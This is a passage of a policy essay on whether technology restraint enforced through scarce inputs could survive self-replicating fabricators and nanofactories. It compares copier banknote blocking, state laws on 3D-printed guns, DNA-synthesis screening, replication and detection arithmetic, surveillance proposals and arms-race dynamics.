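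A leaked file would be useful only to someone with a compatible machine. A different design might need different tools and new tests. Owners could also encrypt their files or sell access to them. Freitas imagines a company that gives nanofactories away and charges for the designs, but adds that this would work only if it had completely secure control over its information. Secrecy also would not prevent independent discovery, which capable AI systems could make much faster.

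| Input | Example | Would it stay scarce? |
|---|---|---|
| Common atoms in a difficult arrangement | Chips, lithography machines | No, if the fabricator can handle the materials and the owner has a design |
| Moderately common elements that are hard to process | Neodymium for magnets | Probably not, if the fabricator can build the processing plant |
| Truly rare elements | Gold, caesium | Yes in large amounts, but much less so in small ones |
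| Particular isotopes | Materials for nuclear weapons | Yes, unless the owner also has starting material and a separation plant |
| Energy, land and cooling | A gigawatt for a data centre | Yes, but a given computation may need far less of them |
| Knowledge | Designs, control software, reaction recipes | Only until someone leaks it or works it out again |

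## Can a machine that makes almost anything be kept from making forbidden things?

If governments can no longer control the inputs, they could try to control the fabricator. Designers have suggested nanofactories that work only inside an enclosure, take orders from a distant computer or make only approved products. Nobody can test these ideas on a nanofactory yet, but colour copiers, 3D printers and DNA synthesisers raise much the same problem. Experience with them suggests that built-in restrictions deter casual users better than determined ones. That may be good enough for a copier, but it is much less reassuring for a nanofactory, because one unrestricted nanofactory could make more.

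### Runaway replicators

The oldest worry is an accident. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that free-living replicators might outcompete living things and consume the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators using about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they converted would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by only about 4°C. Faster replicators would give off more heat and so be easier to detect.

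In "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needs to build machines that could replicate on their own in the wild. A nanofactory can be fixed in place, run on prepared chemicals and outside power, and have no way to use natural materials or evolve. Production can still grow exponentially, because whole factories can make more factories. In "You have been 'grey gooed'" (2004), Drexler added that this approach is simpler and more efficient, so manufacturers would have little reason to choose the dangerous one.

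The argument is convincing about accidents. Jacobstein (2006) writes in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a machine taken out of such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". But someone could build a free-living replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and wanted governments to prohibit it. They were more concerned about ordinary weapons, which would be easier to make and would attract more investment. An enclosure would not stop a factory's owner from making those weapons.

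### Instructions from outside

Merkle's broadcast architecture keeps the building plans in one central computer, which sends simple instructions to a large number of small constructors. Freitas and Merkle report that Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders" because they can barely follow an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. They hold no plans, so they stop when the signal stops. Living cells use a similar arrangement, in which DNA stays in the nucleus and sends out messages to as many as ten million ribosomes.

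Freitas and Merkle call this architecture "inherently safe" because no constructor can work alone. They also list as an advantage that the central computer can quickly redirect the constructors to build something new. This is a drawback for control because, although the arrangement protects the public from the constructors themselves, whoever runs the computer can direct them to build forbidden things.

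Encryption could help if the constructors obeyed only instructions from an authorised sender. The Foresight guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, include this idea. Drexler, Merkle and others drew them up as voluntary rules for developers. Freitas and Merkle list the main ones:

- Replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment.
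- Their instructions should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan.
- They should depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient, or on signals from outside.
- Replicating systems should keep records that inspectors can check.
- Developers should share the ability to make such machines only with responsible groups, but almost anyone may have the products.

The last rule matters most for restraint, because it treats a factory differently from the things it makes. It also depends on developers agreeing to it. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Freitas and Merkle, became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000. Jacobstein, who led the later revisions, admits that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made them harder to accept. By 2006 the guidelines had become scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves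 from 0 to 5.

Jacobstein is also frank about the limits of built-in controls. He writes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most of them.

In 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix founded with Mike Treder, went further and proposed giving people sealed personal nanofactories that would make only approved designs. A single international body would run the programme, and a factory would stop working if anyone tried to open it. Most restrictions on existing machines instead let the machine make anything not on a forbidden list. An approved list is safer because the factory only has to recognise permitted products, not weapons. But somebody has to examine every new design, which could slow honest inventors and would give the examiner a great deal of power.

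### Copiers and banknotes

Colour copiers became good enough in the 1980s and 1990s to worry central banks. Copier makers responded by adding circuits that recognise banknotes. A group of more than two dozen central banks later developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which companies voluntarily build into printers, scanners and image-editing software. The system blocks the processing of images that it recognises as protected banknotes.

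Several things made agreement easy. A few large companies made most of the machines, and blocking banknotes cost them almost no sales because hardly any honest customer needs to copy one. Central banks also design the banknotes, so they can add features that machines can detect. Many notes carry a pattern of small rings that some copiers recognise. Because the forbidden product is marked in this way, software can usually identify it reliably.

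People still print fake money on digital equipment. According to the US Secret Service, inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60 per cent of the counterfeit currency recovered in the United States in 2013, up from less than 1 per cent about 20 years earlier. Blocking evidently did not keep digital counterfeiting rare, but these figures do not show that it had no effect, because cheap printers became far more common over the same period. Nobody knows how many people gave up when their copier would not copy a banknote.

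Society can tolerate this result because it has other defences against forgery. Shops check for watermarks, raised ink and special paper that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce. Many colour laser printers also add tiny yellow dots that identify the machine, which can help the police trace a fake. A single forged note does little damage compared with what one forbidden weapon could do.

### 3D printers and guns

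Gun parts are a harder case. In 2026, New York became the first US state to require 3D printers to block them, according to Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) records that the governor signed the requirement on 27 May as part of a budget bill. Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and block any match.

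The rule does not apply yet. Under *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* (Public.Law), a group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. If the experts decide that blocking is not technically feasible, the state does not have to write any. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, reports that the mandate would begin in 2029 at the earliest. It covers computer-controlled machines that cut material away as well as 3D printers.

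California's law, Assembly Bill 2047, is weaker than its supporters first wanted. Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). An earlier version (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026) would have banned, from December 2029, sales of printers without blocking technology. It would also have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns.

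The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), has no such crime and no fixed starting date. The state waits for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state then has up to two years to issue its rules, and the sales ban starts a year after they are issued. If ASTM publishes just before the deadline of 1 July 2029, the ban could begin as late as mid-2032. If ASTM misses the deadline, the state can stop checking for a standard, and the ban may never begin.

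Other states rejected blocking or chose a different approach. In Washington, *House Bill 2321* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) would have required blocking features that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not override. BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists the bill as dead on 12 March. The governor signed a second bill, HB 2320, on 24 March, according to NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026). That law concerns what a person intends to make and has little effect on normal printing, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

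Colorado also banned making guns with a 3D printer, effective 1 July 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Prohibit Three-Dimensional Printing Firearms & Components* (2026). Steamboat Pilot's *To avoid governor's veto, Colorado Democrats drop key provision* (2026) reports that legislators dropped a proposed ban on selling the digital designs after the governor said he would not sign the bill otherwise.

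The industry is divided over blocking. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reports that printer manufacturers helped write New York's law. In California, the opponents included a printer retailer, an aerospace company and several hobbyist workshops, as well as the National Rifle Association, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work".

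No state has results yet that show who is right. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technique is mature and ready to use. The digital rights group EFF calls print blocking "simply unfeasible". EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger, for example, might look like a part for turning a rifle into a machine gun. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that gun parts often have the same shape as harmless objects, so no reliable test is possible and ASTM will never publish a standard.

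Stevenson's prediction is too confident. Software could catch exact copies and close variants of known files, and a standards body might consider that worthwhile even if the software missed some guns. The earlier California bill barred the standards from requiring a perfect detection rate.

False alarms may be the larger difficulty. Lieb reports that the world has more than three million 3D printers. If each prints 100 objects a year and one object in 100,000 is a gun part, they produce 3,000 gun parts among 300 million objects. Software that caught 95 per cent of the gun parts and wrongly blocked one harmless object in 1,000 would stop 2,850 gun parts and about 300,000 harmless objects, so more than 99 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. These usage figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the forbidden product is rare and looks like permitted ones.

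The available crime figures don't show how much blocking would help. US police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but Lieb notes that the federal report doesn't include how many came from printers. Both states' rules cover new sales, so they wouldn't affect printers already in people's homes.

### DNA synthesisers

A DNA synthesiser builds a strand of DNA from a sequence the user types in. Most laboratories order DNA from companies that own large synthesisers. Before filling an order, many of these companies compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, began in 2009 as a voluntary agreement among a handful of firms.

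A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA itself, so an outside company may never see the order. Screening then has to happen inside the machine or on the manufacturer's server. Manufacturers keep some influence after the sale because their machines generally run on purified chemicals, often in special cartridges, and a supplier could refuse to sell these to a customer who bypassed the checks. Benchtop machines also make mostly short strands, which limits what an owner can do with the machine.

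The United States has tried to encourage screening through research funding. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded laboratories were to buy only from suppliers that screen. Makers of benchtop machines were to check their customers and build in the ability to screen sequences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require suppliers to screen, whoever pays for the DNA.

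Elsewhere, Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024 that includes benchtop machines, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. With such uneven rules, careful companies have reason to worry about losing customers to careless ones, which is why many of the larger suppliers have asked for common rules.

Tests of screening have given mixed results. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that screening programs missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After the developers improved the programs, they caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Neither test covered benchtop machines. The second test shows that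 screening can improve quickly when somebody finds a gap, provided every machine receives the update.

### What made restriction easier?

The same few conditions explain most of the difference between the three machines. A nanofactory would meet some of them only at first:

| | Copiers | 3D printers | Benchtop DNA synthesisers | Nanofactories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few manufacturers? | Yes, when blocking began | No | Yes | Probably, at first |
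| Easily recognised forbidden product? | Yes, central banks mark it | Only known designs | Known sequences, and some new ones | Some weapons, but hardly a computer |
| Needs special supplies? | No | No | Yes | Not if it runs on simple chemicals |
| Would blocking trouble honest users? | Hardly at all | Often | Some researchers | Very often |
| Can the machine copy itself? | No | In part | No | Yes, if it makes all its own parts |

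Recognizing forbidden products would be especially difficult for a nanofactory, because the danger may depend on quantity. A forbidden AI system might be trained on 100,000 processors, but a single processor is harmless, so inspecting the design would not be enough. The factory, and every other factory the same owner could use, would need a reliable count of what it had already made. The audit trails in the Foresight guidelines could supply this count if owners could not alter them.

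An owner might also have the factory make the parts of a forbidden product and then assemble them elsewhere. Pumps, gears and motors have thousands of legitimate uses, and the factory cannot determine what its owner will build from them. Limiting the factory to an approved list of finished products would help only if owners could not take those products apart.

Restrictions on what a machine can make would be easier to enforce if it needed special supplies, as DNA synthesisers do. The guidelines recommend designing machines to depend on an artificial ingredient for this reason. However, buyers would usually prefer a machine that runs on cheap propane to one that needs its manufacturer's cartridges, and a general-purpose fabricator might be able to make the ingredient itself.

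### One unrestricted machine can make more

Someone who gets round the restriction on a copier has one unrestricted copier, which cannot print another. The harm grows with the number of people who do this, so a restriction that stops 95 per cent of would-be counterfeiters prevents most of the harm.

3D printers like RepRap can make some of their own parts, but each new printer still takes a person's time and money. A nanofactory that could make all its own parts would remove most of that time and expense, and its owner could make every copy without the restriction on forbidden products.

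The chance that at least one factory escapes its restrictions rises quickly with the number in use. If each of *N* factories independently has a chance *q* of escaping in a year, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

If each of a million factories has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping its controls, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63 per cent. With ten million factories, it is more than 99.99 per cent. Real escapes would not be independent, because one software flaw could affect every factory of the same model.

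After that, how fast the number of unrestricted factories grows depends on how long each takes to copy itself. At an hour per copy, as in Drexler's desktop design, one factory could become a million in 20 hours. At a month per copy, it would take 20 months. Limits on feedstock and heat removal would slow both down. At the low figure of 0.8 kilowatts of waste heat each, a million working factories would give off 0.8 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide. But a thousand would give off only as much as a large office building might, and a small actor may not need more than that.

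The most important restriction is the one on making more nanofactories. If an ordinary nanofactory could make computers and furniture but not another nanofactory, each escape from control would stay small. But a machine that can make nearly anything can also make nearly all of its own parts, and software that blocks only complete factories would have the same trouble recognizing what to block as software that blocks guns.

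A household machine would be safer without equipment for mechanosynthesis, because nobody could use software to unlock a tool it did not have. It could instead join ready-made blocks about a micrometre wide. Its owner would depend on imported blocks, but could still assemble a wide range of products from them, including some forbidden ones. The plants that made the blocks would do all the chemistry, so governments would have a few large sites to guard instead of millions of small machines.

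This arrangement sacrifices part of a nanofactory's appeal, since households could no longer turn simple chemicals into finished goods. Someone would also still control the plants that can make everything, including more plants, so the restrictions on everyone else's machines would depend on how reliable those people were.

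## What would such machines do to restraint enforced through scarce inputs?

The effect on restraint would depend mostly on who has the machines. If a few large states had self-replicating industry, they would no longer depend on each other's suppliers, but small actors would gain little. If only a few owners had nanofactories, the nanofactory itself would become the input to control. If many people had them, hardly any manufactured product could still serve as a chokepoint, and restraint would have to rest on something else, such as monitoring or defence.

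| Who has fabricators? | What could suppliers still deny to rival states? | What could they still deny to small actors? | How long might this last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Advanced chips, for now | Advanced chips and nuclear material | Years for chips, decades for nuclear material |
| Large states, with self-replicating industry | Very little, once each state has a full set of industries | Chips, nuclear material and the industry itself | As long as the states agree on what to sell |
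| A few owners, with nanofactories | Nanofactories, to states without one | Nanofactories | Until one goes missing or somebody builds another |
| Many people, with nanofactories | Some nuclear material | Nuclear material | Unclear |

### If nobody has a general-purpose fabricator

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that control through a scarce material can last. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen quotes the weapons designer Ted Taylor on how little a crude bomb needs besides plutonium, and adds that we are fortunate nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other private organisation has ever had a nuclear weapon. The control has been weaker against states, nine of which now have the bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United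 States did, and would have needed only another year or two without spies.

Control over chips will probably not last as long, because programmers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer of them. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading country stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress might slow during a halt, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

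### If large states have self-replicating industry

A self-copying factory of ordinary machines may have to be nearly as large as an industrial economy, so its first owners would probably be large states. Such a state could eventually make its own version of anything its rivals refused to sell. The hardest products, such as EUV lithography machines, might take years, but after that its former suppliers could no longer restrain it by refusing to sell.

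States would also lose a reason to stay on good terms. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997), then at the University of Maryland, predicted that local production from local materials would replace much of world trade. Trade gives states a shared interest in a stable order. Gubrud expected this interest to fade just as new machines made the oceans, Antarctica and space worth fighting over.

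A sect or small company could not run an industry of this size, so it would still depend on what the large states sold. The danger is that those states would have far more to sell. If smugglers divert one chip in 10,000, they get 1,000 chips from an output of ten million, but a million from an output of ten billion. Export controls would have to improve as fast as production grew just to keep the number of diverted chips constant.

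Between large states, the size of each economy would matter more than who supplied whom. If two states double their industry every year but one starts three years late, the late starter will stay an eighth of the other's size for as long as both keep doubling. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether twice a rival's GDP could be worth a 30-year technological lead. A country that far ahead could force everyone else to observe a halt, but this would be close to the world government that control through scarce inputs was supposed to avoid.

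### If a few owners have nanofactories

The owners could sell what the factories make without selling the factories themselves. Bostrom recommends something similar for DNA, which a few closely watched companies could make to order so that nobody else needed a synthesiser. Control of the factories would be an unusually strong chokepoint while it lasted, because customers would depend on the owners for a very wide range of goods.

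It would also be unusually easy to lose, because a stolen nanofactory, unlike stolen plutonium, could make more of itself. Even if the chance of losing a factory were only 1 per cent each year, the owners would have only about a 37 per cent chance of going a century without a loss.

Other groups might also build their own. Gubrud expected any leader to be at most a few years ahead, because the cost of developing the technology falls steeply as general knowledge improves. During those years, the leader would have to choose between using its advantage to stop all rivals and preparing to face them as equals. CBN's work fits this expectation, because the company leads the published research on mechanosynthesis but its papers explain its methods to others.

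The owners could do little to restrain each other by withholding materials. They might instead put valuable assets where the other side could destroy them if an agreement failed, as Carlsmith suggests states could do with approved AI data centres. But an owner who exposed a nanofactory in this way could still hide a one-kilogram spare in a suitcase.

### If many people have nanofactories

Bostrom considers restricting materials an excellent defence against some threats, but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments would confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informers, but many cities would still be destroyed. Widespread nanofactories would make many conventional weapons similarly hard to control, because their ingredients would be things like propane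 and air. Nuclear weapons would be an exception because they need particular isotopes.

Restraint on the largest projects could still rely on their need for energy, land and cooling. The operators of a gigawatt data centre, for example, could not hide its power supply or its heat. But nobody can withhold sunlight, so a large solar farm would mainly alert inspectors to a project, and somebody would still have to go in and stop it.

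Watching energy use would catch a state building a vast arsenal but miss a group building a few very destructive weapons. Nielsen calculates that the electricity to match the energy of a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000. Such bombs are hard to make for reasons other than energy, so rationing energy would not prevent them. A forbidden computation might also need far less power on better computers.

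### How much warning would there be?

Growing from one kilogram of machinery to a million tonnes takes about 30 doublings. That is 30 years if each doubling takes a year, about seven months if each takes a week, and a month if each takes a day. People can respond only after they notice the factory, so it matters how many doublings are left at that point.

Waste heat gives a rough answer. Suppose that making a kilogram of machinery releases 100 megajoules of heat, which is Drexler's figure for a system not designed to save energy. Suppose also that inspectors notice a site once it gives off ten megawatts. That threshold is generous to the inspectors, because plenty of ordinary factories give off that much.

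| Time per doubling | One kilogram to a million tonnes | Mass when inspectors notice | Time left after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 30 years | 3,200 tonnes | About 8 years |
| A week | 7 months | 60 tonnes | About 14 weeks |
| A day | 1 month | 9 tonnes | About 17 days |

A slower factory is harder to notice, because it gives off less heat for its size, but it leaves much more time to act. A very efficient factory that released only 3 megajoules per kilogram would stay hidden for about five more doublings.

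Governments have sometimes acted together within months when the provocation was obvious. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in four days, and a coalition began its air campaign five and a half months later. But after an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the Council took more than four years to impose its first sanctions on Iran.

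Under the table's assumptions, a response as fast as the one over Kuwait would come before the million-tonne mark only if the factories took about 13 days or more to double. A response as slow as the one to Iran would come in time only if they took about five and a half months or more. If the factories doubled every day, only forces that already had their orders could act in time.

Gubrud imagined much faster growth, with replicators that copy themselves in 15 minutes and a full military build-up in as little as a day. Heat makes this unlikely on a large scale. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, 1,000 tonnes of machinery copying itself every 15 minutes would give off about 110 gigawatts, as much as a hundred large power stations produce. Even machinery that doubled daily, as in the table, would run short of power before the end, since a million tonnes of it would give off about a fifteenth as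 much power as the whole world now uses.

Ordinary machines would multiply far more slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, or 10 to 20 years for 30 doublings. For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, according to Forethought. An industry of this kind would also start out large enough for its neighbours to see. They would have plenty of warning, but they might not agree on what to do about it.

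These comparisons assume that the owner wants a million tonnes of machinery. That makes sense for a state seeking dominance, but a small group could stop much earlier. If it doubled its machinery every week and stopped at 50 tonnes, it would never reach ten megawatts, and inspectors who relied on heat would not notice it.

### Restraining the technology that ends scarcity

Restraint that depends on scarce inputs must also cover any technology that would make those inputs plentiful. Bostrom, for example, would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to build a bomb in secret. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth that risk. APM is a much harder case, because it would undermine many controls at once and its legitimate uses are far more valuable.

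Restricting scarce inputs could not enforce a ban on the early research, because that research uses hardly any of them. Universities around the world have equipment similar to CBN's. The protein route would be even harder to restrict, since it uses the same methods as medical research.

Researchers now publish this work, so anyone can follow it. A ban might end that, because law-abiding laboratories would stop and any that continued would keep their work secret. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, point out that satellites can detect much of what a nuclear programme needs, whereas inspectors looking for nanotechnology weapons would have to check small laboratories at the level of molecules. They conclude that present methods of monitoring weapons would not detect a nanotechnology weapons project. They also note that the illegal drug trade has survived decades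 of policing, though it is much larger than a laboratory and has to reach millions of customers.

The best chance to detect a secret project to build molecular manufacturing may come after the first experiments but before the first working factory, when the project needs a large staff but has produced little. Gubrud expected a serious attempt to cost billions of dollars and employ as many teams as a government could assemble. Thousands of specialists would stop publishing, and the project would buy a large number of microscopes.

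AI could remove this opportunity by replacing most of the staff. But the AI systems would need chips, which partly favours restraint. Forethought expects rapid growth in physical industry to begin only after AI has greatly accelerated research. If governments can limit advanced AI by controlling chips, they will also slow the research that could make those controls useless. This delay would last only until better software let researchers manage with fewer chips.

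Gubrud thought that governments could verify deployment much more easily than research. A state can show that it is not mass-producing weapons, or preparing plants to do so, by letting its treaty partners install monitoring equipment on its territory. But that equipment would not reveal a single small nanofactory in a basement.

A treaty could also forbid only machines that can make all their own parts, which would leave most research legal, including work on better magnets, membranes and medicines. However, a laboratory could then legally build a machine that makes all but a few of its own parts, and work out in secret how to make the rest.

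### Should governments watch everyone?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument that they may have to. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably stop states from endangering each other, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade.

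Widespread destructive power is so dangerous because people's motives vary so much. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Reforming half of them would not help much if a few hundred are enough to ruin civilisation, and punishment would not deter those who are willing to die.

Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection would require policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. He describes an extreme version of this policing, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He wants some of this capacity in place before anyone needs it, because a newly discovered danger might leave only hours or days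 to respond, while international agreements can take decades.

He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that such a system would be desirable overall. He accepts that it could protect a tyrant from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. Someone could accept his argument as a reason for stronger surveillance and still think the risk of tyranny too great.

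Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if governments stay as limited as they are now. Neither man knows which hypothesis is right. Nielsen takes the danger seriously but wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He proposes looking for forms of surveillance that people could prove beneficial.

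Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, all of the Foresight Institute, propose a design of this kind. An automatic network would watch for dangerous activity and show humans nothing unless it detected something that met criteria agreed in advance. They cite ThinThread, a US National Security Agency system that kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections.

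A network like this would be far better than an officer watching everyone's camera, but its software would have as much trouble telling weapons from harmless objects as the software that blocks gun parts. What happened to ThinThread also shows how easily a government can keep the surveillance without the safeguards.

### Would states keep their promises?

Even if every government could control its own citizens, it might not want to limit its country's growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In an interview with Forethought, he adds that competition makes it hard for countries to choose low growth and stick to it. If a country grew at 3 per cent a year while an equal rival doubled annually, its economy would be about 1/760 the size of the rival's after ten years. It could hardly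 defend itself, so each government would have a strong reason to abandon an agreement to limit growth as soon as it suspected that another might.

Competition may not always win. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. But that handicap is small enough for a country to survive for decades, while falling behind by a factor of two every year would be fatal much sooner. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the interview with Binder, questions the premise that growth would be this fast, commenting that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood".

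Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that every country will race. In his example, rushing to build superintelligent AI carries a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and letting a rival build it first carries a 60 per cent chance. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush as well. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so it has a strong reason to hold back too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one results depends on whether the countries trust each other to hold back.

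This reasoning is weaker for nanofactories. In Carlsmith's example, the country that builds the AI may die along with everyone else. A nanofactory is much less likely to destroy its owner by accident, particularly if it is fixed in place and runs on prepared chemicals. The main danger to other countries is what its owner might choose to do with it. A government could therefore want one whatever its rivals did, as in an ordinary arms race.

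Gubrud thought self-replication would make that race worse than the nuclear one. If two equal powers are both doubling their forces, the one that starts one doubling period later has half as many weapons until it catches up, so each would want to start at the first sign that the other had. When their forces met at sea and in space, the side that struck first could gain a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence might not prevent this, because nanotechnology could provide deep shelters for whole populations and vast numbers of missile interceptors. Bostrom also lists APM among the technologies that might one day tempt states to strike first.

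Drexler puts more weight on how much everyone could gain. He has argued that when a technology promises enormous wealth, a larger share of it matters much less than getting there safely. Suppose that two equal powers could each become a thousand times richer in peace, or that one could seize everything and become two thousand times richer. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, winning everything is only about 10 per cent better than sharing. An attack would then make sense only if its chance of success were above 91 per cent, even if failure left the attacker as rich as before.

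To make sharing safe, Drexler also favours enough openness for each side to confirm that the other's military preparations are defensive. This would address the fear that drives the race Gubrud describes. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if possible, might also help states cooperate. But the calculation assumes that governments mainly want wealth. Some want territory, status or power over a particular neighbour, and a nanofactory cannot make more of those. Gubrud expected the worst quarrels to be over unclaimed resources in the oceans and in space, which is a reason to settle who owns them before anyone can reach them.

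### Could defence replace prohibition?

Peterson and her colleagues think defending against a nanotechnology attack would be easier than preventing anyone from attempting one. They build on Drexler's idea of an "active shield", a network of machines that would detect and stop hostile devices. Many parties would run the machines and watch one another, so that people would not have to trust any single government. The design would be public, and everyone would switch the system on at the same time.

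Engineers could probably design much of the shield before anyone could build it, since they can simulate molecular machines in advance. But the same simulations would help people design weapons. If one country was close to being able to build its designs, its rivals might fear an attack and strike first, even if nobody wanted a war. Peterson and her colleagues admit that they see "no simple answer" to this problem. They also say the shield would need computers much more secure than today's, because an attacker who took over the network would control its weapons.

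The proposal is closer to a world government than it first appears. Its supporters say the shield would have an effective monopoly of force and would use it against anyone who broke the rules. Spreading control among many parties would make abuse harder, but a country that disagreed with the rules still could not opt out.

Gubrud doubted that weaker arrangements would survive a crisis. Countries that threaten each other tend to withdraw from inspections when inspections matter most, and with self-replicating factories, a few days outside the agreement could be decisive. He therefore wanted states to set up controls while relations were good, beginning with a ban on weapons in orbit and further nuclear disarmament. He thought they would eventually need a single security system, though each could keep its own domestic laws. He recognised that this timetable would be difficult because the public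 pays least attention to arms control when the danger of war seems low.

### What would restraint cost?

Halting a dangerous technology also delays its benefits. Carlsmith estimates this trade-off for AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, and he assumes a 0.1 per cent annual chance of some other disaster that would end or permanently cripple civilisation. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, each further year of delay has to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thinks a few years of delay could easily achieve this, because researchers would make the simplest safety improvements first, but he is less sure about decades.

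The same reasoning raises a problem for a long reflection. If the reflection took a thousand years or more and the halt did nothing about other dangers, one of them would probably cause a disaster before the reflection ended. If APM could reduce some of those dangers, for example by providing shelters or better medicine, a permanent ban would have a serious drawback even for someone who cared only about the distant future.

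Carlsmith prefers repeated decisions to one long ban. Regulators would allow each new stage of development once its builders had shown it was safe enough, and would weigh the downsides of waiting each time. A similar rule for APM might allow machines that make a few materials, then require a review before anyone built a machine that could copy itself.

However, international reviews would be difficult to run. Inspectors would need to see a project's most valuable secrets to judge whether it was safe, and Carlsmith expects rival governments to assume that some inspectors would pass these on. A nanofactory's secrets would be the designs and reaction recipes that a small actor could not easily work out for itself, so a leak could give away the information the review was meant to protect.
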